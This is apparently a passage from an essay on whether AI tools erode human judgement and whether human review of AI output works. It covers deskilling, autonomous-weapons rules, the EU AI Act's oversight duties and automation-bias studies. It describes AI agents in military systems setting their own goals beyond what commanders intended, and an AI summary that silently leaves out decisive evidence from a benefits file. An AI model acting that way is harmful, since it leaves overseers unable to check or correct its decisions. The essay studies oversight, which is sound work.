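A direct test would follow people whose job is to judge. For a year, a benefits office could give half of its new caseworkers a program's recommended decision in every case, and have the other half decide alone and see the recommendation afterwards. Both groups would then decide unfamiliar cases without help. If the deskilling argument is right, the first group would miss more of what mattered in those cases.

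### Skills nobody misses

An obvious reply to Vallor is that earlier tools also removed skills and people were better off. People have worried about lost abilities at least since Socrates, who feared that writing would weaken memory, but few now regret learning to write.

The computer scientist Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts much of this. Most people no longer grind grain, navigate by the stars or look up logarithms, and few think they should. But a task can become unnecessary while an ability people gained by doing it remains necessary. A doctor doesn't need to calculate every dose by hand, but she should still notice when a dose is ten times too high. Yao suggests asking whether an exercise served only to make a product or also to teach judgement.

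Logarithm tables pass this test, since engineers who have never opened one can still tell when a bridge design is unsafe. Satellite navigation is a harder case. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, cite research finding that people who constantly rely on it become worse at finding their way. Most drivers accept this because their phones nearly always work and they only want to reach their destination.

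To extend the reply to judgement, its defenders would have to show that people who stop making one kind of decision remain good at other decisions that drew on that experience. A retired magistrate who never sentences anyone again loses nothing she needs. But a serving magistrate who lets a program handle all the shoplifting cases might have less sense of what an ordinary theft looks like when an unusual one reaches her. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai object that moral skills are valuable in themselves, so becoming a better cook could not make up for losing them. This is a reason to take the loss seriously if it occurs, but it isn't evidence that delegation will cause it.

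### Time for harder judgements

A more hopeful reply is that machines will take over routine decisions and leave people free for the difficult ones. Sometimes they clearly do give people more to decide. Boyd describes Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame. Delivery robots bring her meals, so she need not depend on other people's kindness to eat, and she still goes out to eat with friends. ChatGPT gives her practice problems in a format her screen reader can read, which let her succeed in required science and mathematics courses. Living without these tools had not given her more practice at making choices, because she had fewer choices to make.

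Eisikovits and Feldman doubt that most workers will benefit in this way. They argue that companies buy AI largely to employ fewer people, and that not everyone who loses their job can become a strategist. Someone might answer that people with more leisure could exercise judgement in their families and hobbies. They reply that the loss is certain, while the benefit depends on good public policy and on people choosing to use their free time actively.

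Delegation also creates a problem for training, because people usually learn to handle hard cases by handling many easy ones first. If a program decides every straightforward asylum claim, a new official may see only the disputed ones, and she will have to recognise what is unusual about them without having seen the usual kind. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, whom Boyd quotes, raises the same problem about checking AI's work, which is hard for a person who has never mastered the field.

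An employer who relies on this reply should therefore be able to show that experienced staff decide hard cases better now that a machine handles the routine ones, and that staff who joined after the change eventually decide them equally well. The second result matters more, because the experienced staff learned on the routine cases and will retire.

### Advisers that ask questions

The third reply is that machines could train judgement if developers designed them to. Boyd compares AI to an electric bicycle, which can take a rider further or let him stop pedalling. With study mode, OpenAI tries to take students further by having ChatGPT ask them guiding questions instead of simply giving the answer.

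Landes, Voinea and Uszkai work out what this would mean for moral advice. Suppose Sonja is thinking of going for a walk. Rahij can tell her that it is raining, or he can point at the window. Either way she learns that it is raining, but if he points, she sees it for herself and does not have to trust him. An adviser that tells users what is right acts as an "authority machine", while an "inspiration machine" draws their attention to something and leaves them to reach the conclusion.

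The authors think that some apparently modest proposals are still authority machines. One kind of adviser would ask users to enter their own values and then recommend whatever fits those values. Although this seems to respect users, it would give them no reason to reconsider their values, which most people already believe are better than other people's. The authors prefer a Socratic adviser.

A question can also be an instruction, as most people would understand if asked, "Are you sure you want the steak and not the vegan pizza?" An adviser also needs enough standing for users to take its questions seriously, but not so much that they just try to guess the expected answer. This balance may be hard to strike. In Ethan Landes's later experiments, people seemed to defer to any advice that looked good enough, and they might treat questions the same way.

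The right test, from Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, is whether users are better off than before when the adviser is no longer available. The third reply succeeds only if people who have used a Socratic adviser for some months judge new cases better, on their own, than people who have never used one. The Turkish students who practised mathematics with hints did not meet that standard. They did about as well as students who had no AI, so the design prevented the harm but produced no lasting gain. An adviser for moral questions might do better, particularly for people who have nobody else to argue with. For Coeckelbergh, who thinks people develop judgement in political life, it would still be a poor substitute for other citizens, because it has no interests of its own to defend.

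### If machines did every task well

Most of these worries assume that people will sometimes need the judgement they have lost, because a machine will fail or be unavailable. Yao drops that assumption and imagines an AI system that carries out any task perfectly once somebody has specified the goal, the limits and the system's role. The system makes no factual mistakes, treats people without bias and can explain how its output serves the goal. Yao asks what reason anyone would still have to learn if such a system existed.

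A perfectly executed task can still be the wrong task. A city with the best possible traffic plan for reducing delays must still decide whether it should have aimed at fewer accidents, cleaner air or cheaper housing. Yao lists five capacities that people would still need. Four are the capacities to set and revise goals, to give reasons for relying on an output, to contest it, and to refuse to use a system and rebuild the practice without it. The fifth is the capacity to take part in shared activities, such as seminars and case conferences, in which people learn what counts as a good reason.

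Yao calls the loss of these "capacity dissolution", which differs from deskilling. An agency may have excellent specialists, an accurate system and a formal right of appeal, while an applicant can find nobody who can tell her why the rule is as it is. The early signs can look like progress, because the letters are clearer and the decisions come faster.

Schools already face this problem, because a good essay no longer shows that its author can weigh evidence. Yao would let students use AI for a research essay but have them justify their main sources, compare a generated claim with the original document and answer an objection they have not seen. If the essays improved but the students could not defend their choice of sources, the school would change the assignment. Before introducing any system, an institution should ask "what will people stop learning if this system works?", although the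 answer will often be something that nobody needs.

This argument does not depend on machines making mistakes, so better machines do not weaken it. But part of its strength comes from Yao's stipulation that the perfect system has no authority to choose goals or to decide whose interests count. If a system could also choose goals well, the argument would need a reason why people should choose them anyway. Tasioulas gives one such reason for criminal sentencing, that somebody must answer to the person sentenced. Eisikovits and Feldman give another, that using one's own judgement is a large part of living well, whatever machines can do.

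The two reasons apply to different people. Yao accepts that nobody can understand everything they depend on, and asks only that enough people in the right places can explain and challenge what machines do. A young woman could agree and still leave that work to others, but she would find it harder to hand over decisions about her own life. If she does not know whether she wants to move abroad or stay near her parents, she has no task to give even a system that carries out specified tasks perfectly.

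Public officials face a similar difficulty. The council that had an agent arrange its replacement buses had never decided whether a two-hour wait counted as being stranded. A perfect agent would have asked, and an official who had once planned the routes herself and taken calls from waiting passengers would probably have had a good answer. Nobody has yet tested how well an official would answer if machines had planned every route since before she was hired.

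## Does keeping a person in the process keep judgement in it?

Laws seldom forbid automated decisions, and more often require a person to review the machine's output or approve it before anything happens. This is attractive because it seems to combine the machine's accuracy with a person who exercises judgement and answers for the result, but a person can approve a decision without being in a position to judge it.

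### What the rules require

The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Their expert group's December draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use of such weapons within the law. It was unclear how direct this judgement had to be. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair had asked during 2025 whether people could exercise it before the weapon selects a target. In January 2026, he moved the phrase from the draft's section on existing law to its section on duties specific to these weapons, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

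The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said that the report requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Turkey stated for the United Nations record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

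The requirement does not yet bind anyone. The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the convention works by consensus and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed, as reported in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

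The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this is department policy, the department can change it without Congress's approval. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American officials explained that "appropriate" was a flexible term and did not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use it.

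Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that help decide who receives welfare benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as welfare and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

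Article 14 is the most specific of these rules about what the person must be able to do. But an official with the power to override a machine also needs a way to notice when it is wrong.

### Approving an interpreted picture

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that some military systems take human judgement away. Davidovic considers AI agents that combine information from many sources into a single picture of a battlefield. A person may still approve every strike, but bases that approval on the picture the agents produce.

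Older software also combined information, but its developers had to decide in advance what it should look for and when it should consult a person. An agent built on a language model can take a commander's instruction in ordinary words and work out the steps itself. It decides whether it needs more information and whether to ask anyone, which Davidovic calls initiative. It also interprets information, so if two reports disagree about how many vehicles passed, it may conclude that they describe the same group or that the disagreement itself matters. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes, and its memory of earlier events affects how it interprets new ones.

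Davidovic then proposes a minimum standard for human judgement: it must be part of what explains and justifies what happened. She means explanation in the everyday sense, the factors people would mention first if asked why this target was hit and not another. These are usually the operation's aims and the information about possible targets. If an agent has interpreted both, she argues, the remaining human judgement explains too little to meet this standard.

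One objection is that people exercised judgement earlier, when they designed and tested the system. Davidovic accepts that people don't have to carry out every step themselves, but she thinks their judgement can be too far removed from an outcome to serve its purposes, such as making weapons safer or showing who is responsible. An agent that sets its own intermediate goals and changes its plans based on what it remembers may do things that neither the developers' nor the commander's intentions adequately explain.

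Davidovic's reply is strongest for agents with broad instructions. Developers could also write a limit in ordinary code, which the language model cannot reinterpret, so that the system never presents an identification as firm unless two independent sources support it. She recommends components of this kind, and the developers' judgement would then explain much of the system's behaviour. Still, they would have judged a type of situation, as a bank does when it sets a minimum credit score, and nobody would have judged the particular vehicle being identified.

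She also considers supervision while the agent is working, but doubts that people could follow its decisions quickly enough without help from another AI system, which would do some interpreting of its own. The people in charge would then be judging whether one machine was checking another properly, rather than whether the target was legitimate.

The most natural objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who hears from a police officer that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun. The officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent man. The officer's omission explains this mistake much better than the prosecutor's approval does. Davidovic concludes that human approval in such cases is "window dressing", and that relying on it distracts governments from better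 testing and other safeguards.

The comparison supports only a weaker conclusion. Commanders and ministers have always relied on staff to select and interpret information for them, and it would be strange to say they never exercised judgement. The difference with an agent is that no person selects the information. The prosecutor can ask the officer why he withheld the video, and he has to answer for it. If an agent left it out, part of the decision involved no human judgement, even though the prosecutor used her own judgement on the rest.

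Approval is also worth more when the person can check the evidence independently. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. The operator sees on the video that he has no weapon, so nothing happens to him. She could correct the system because she had the video as well as the system's description of the man.

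The UN rule might not cover the case that worries Davidovic. The September report is about combinations of weapons and other components that can attack without a human operator intervening. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that this loose wording could include sensors and analysis programs merely because they can feed information to such a weapon. But if no weapon in the network can fire until a person approves, the program that prepared the information for that person seems to fall outside the definition, however much interpreting it did.

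### The benefits officer

Suppose a man applies for help with his rent, and his file is 40 pages long. The benefits officer's screen shows a four-line summary, a risk score of 81 out of 100, and two options, "refuse" and "refer for investigation". According to the summary, £9,000 reached the man's account in March and he did not declare it. The summary leaves out a letter on page 31, in which his sister explains that he is holding the money to pay for their mother's funeral.

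The officer has to choose, but much has been settled before she starts. She will not weigh the letter, because she doesn't know it exists. The score estimates how likely the man is to have misreported his savings, but the legal question is whether he is entitled to help, which he might be even if he filled in the form badly. Both options rest on the assumption that he has done something wrong. Another officer, given only the file, might have telephoned him.

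Thomas A. Smith's warning about systems that prepare the record applies here, as does Stader's point that a program's output hides earlier human judgements. But not everything hidden from the officer is a human judgement. Paper forms also restrict what officials consider, and a form with no space for money held on someone else's behalf could have caused the same mistake. The form's designers, though, made that choice once for everybody, and an applicant could read the form and complain about it. A language model selects different facts for each summary. No person decided that a letter about a funeral was irrelevant, so the applicant has no such decision to find and challenge.

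If the officer refuses him, Davidovic's test gives a clear result, because the missing letter explains the refusal better than anything the officer thought. But the officer could have opened the file. A defender of human review will say that reviewers are there to do that, so it matters how often they do.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them to most events but occasionally missed one. Students with the computer noticed only 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. Both groups could see the instruments, which were always right. Some students also followed the computer's instructions when those instructions contradicted the instruments.

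Professionals do this too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 per cent of the time and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20 per cent of the time, and even the most experienced only 46 per cent. Experience helped considerably, which makes deskilling a bigger worry.

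Training may not solve the problem. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI that taught them to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice into which the researchers had put errors on three of the six. The first group scored 85 per cent and the second 73 per cent. The study is small, but it is a poor sign for Article 14, which relies partly on overseers being aware of automation bias.

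Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) found much the same with reasoning puzzles, in three experiments with 1,372 people who could consult a chatbot. In the first, access to a chatbot that gave correct answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with working alone, and access to one that gave wrong answers lowered it by 15. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their scores, but a faulty chatbot still made them less accurate. People care less about a puzzle in an online experiment than about a patient or an applicant, but the participants could have checked every answer by thinking for a minute, and a benefits officer cannot check a summary that way.

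Some evidence from real work points the other way. A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a program that scored the risk to the child in each call. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a score. Like the operator with the video, the staff had evidence that did not come from the score, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records.

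This may be the most important difference between the studies, though not the only one. The students and the radiologists could also see the evidence for themselves, and many still followed the machine. Independent evidence seems to be necessary for catching this kind of mistake, but not sufficient. The hotline staff had to deal with the evidence because talking to callers was their job, whereas the students could leave the computer to monitor the instruments. A benefits officer who sees a summary first is more like the students.

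In 2022 Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, drew on such findings to assess 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He also found that, by assuming people can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and to blame the person overseeing them when something goes wrong. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead.

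The Allegheny result shows that Green's pessimism about reviewers is not always warranted, but it supports his proposal. The hotline's staff did well under particular conditions, and an agency should have to check whether it has those conditions before relying on its own staff. Article 14 does not require this check. It requires developers to make effective oversight possible but sets no test of how many errors the overseers catch.

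### Judging when to rely on a machine

Wood and Rebera are more hopeful, though they share many of the same doubts. They accept that a person who must approve each step, or who watches and can intervene, may be too slow, too tired or too trusting to do so properly. But they argue that people can also exercise practical judgement about the machine itself, by deciding when to use it, for what, and within what limits. They discuss opaque systems, whose users cannot see how an input leads to an output. A skilled animal handler cannot see inside an animal's head either, but she learns from small signs what it is likely to do and when it is close to its limit.

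Wood and Rebera's default is that a commander should not use an opaque system, and she should consider one only if she expects to run out of judgement without it. They treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and stress use up and rest restores, and they add that a veteran needs less of it for a given decision than a beginner does. In their example, a commander can cope with the threats she currently faces but could not if the enemy opened another front. She should first look for subordinates who can help, or for simpler software whose behaviour is predictable. If she finds neither, she might let an opaque system handle one narrow task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, with limits on where and for how long. If she knows little about the system, the limits should be tighter, and if she knows almost nothing, she should not use it.

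This partly answers Davidovic. The commander's decision comes much closer to the outcome than the developers' testing did, and she makes it with a particular situation in mind. Her decision explains most of what a system does if she allows it to intercept missiles over one area for one night, but very little if she lets it determine what she knows about everyone in the area. Wood and Rebera's proposal therefore works best for narrow tasks whose results people can easily see.

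It also depends on people learning what a system is like, which requires feedback. The animal handler finds out quickly when she has misread the animal. If the benefits officer wrongly refuses a man who never appeals, she will probably never learn of her mistake, and after a thousand such files she may feel she knows the program well. Systems also change. Wood and Rebera note that developers may replace a model before anyone has fully reviewed it, and an agent with a memory may behave differently next month even if nobody replaces it.

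Wood and Rebera answer the worry about deskilling by saying that someone who delegates only when necessary will still do most of the judging. They even suggest that a person who delegated correctly should have almost no capacity for judgement left at the end of the day, because otherwise she delegated too much. This is unwise if something unexpected may happen late in the day. She also has to estimate how much capacity she has left while she is getting tired. Wood and Rebera rely on superiors to notice her tiredness and take the decision away from her. A good army may manage this, but a supervisor in a benefits office may be the person who wants more files finished that day.

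Wood and Rebera also claim that machines lack this kind of judgement because nobody can codify it, an argument that trained networks have already weakened. Their practical advice doesn't depend on this claim, because even if the missile system could judge, somebody would still have to decide whether to trust it on a given occasion.

### Making agreement harder

Other proposals change what the reviewer has to do. The best tested is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tried this with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. People were less likely to accept bad advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were shown a recommendation with an explanation. They also liked these versions less, which may make employers and software companies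 reluctant to use them.

Deciding first may make reviewers stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded their own view first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have become attached to their first answer. If a program is usually right, stubborn reviewers could do more harm than compliant ones, as the dermatologist who overrode her program at random did.

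Iannuccilli's *A Philosophical Approach to Judicial AI* combines several of these ideas in a mock-up for a hospital with too few intensive-care beds. "Judicial" here means that the system presents arguments for competing decisions, as the two sides do in court. The user writes down her first thoughts, then sees three options based on fairness, efficiency and human value, with the consequences of each. She has to give her moral reasons in writing, wait for a timer to run out, and answer a question about whether she has merely been following the system before she can confirm her decision or start again.

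Iannuccilli has not tested the design on users. Asking users for their first thoughts is sensible, and showing them three options is better than showing one. But the system still writes all three, and users may not think of a fourth, such as moving patients to another hospital, once they have seen the list. The timer gives the user more time but no new information, so a benefits officer could spend ten minutes looking at her summary and still know nothing about the funeral.

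Requiring reasons for agreement as well as for departure addresses the imbalance that Thomas A. Smith criticised. Some evidence suggests that the imbalance matters. In a 2025 experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI system's suggestions, Jacob Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they reported, which made agreeing the easier option. If the officer has to write a paragraph either way, she no longer saves time by agreeing.

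However, she can write the paragraph by copying the summary, or have a language model write it. An office could make this harder by asking her to cite the page of the file that most supports the applicant. She could not do this from the summary, and while looking for the page she might well find the sister's letter. Telling her that somebody will check whether her decisions are right would also help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance, but not when they had to answer for other things.

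The office can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Airport X-ray machines sometimes show screeners a picture of a weapon that is not in the bag, to see whether they notice it. A benefits office could insert a few invented files whose summaries omit something decisive, and count how often its officers find the omission. If they find one in ten, the office knows that its review is mostly a formality. The office would need to repeat this test regularly, since officers who check carefully when a program is new may stop after seeing it get hundreds of files right.

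To find out how often real summaries go wrong, officers could read some files in full before looking at the screen. Suppose the office handles 2,000 applications a month, and officers read one in twenty this way. If 4 per cent of summaries leave out something that would change the result, officers should find about four among the 100 files they read. The office could then estimate that about 80 applicants a month are affected, but the check would not help the 76 or so whose files were not in the sample.

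To protect them, an officer would have to read the whole file before every refusal. If the program recommends refusing 300 of the 2,000 applicants and each file takes 20 minutes, that takes 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job. Reading these files would not catch mistakes in the others, such as a summary that led an officer to award somebody too little. But in the case of the man with the funeral money, an officer would have read his sister's letter before refusing him.
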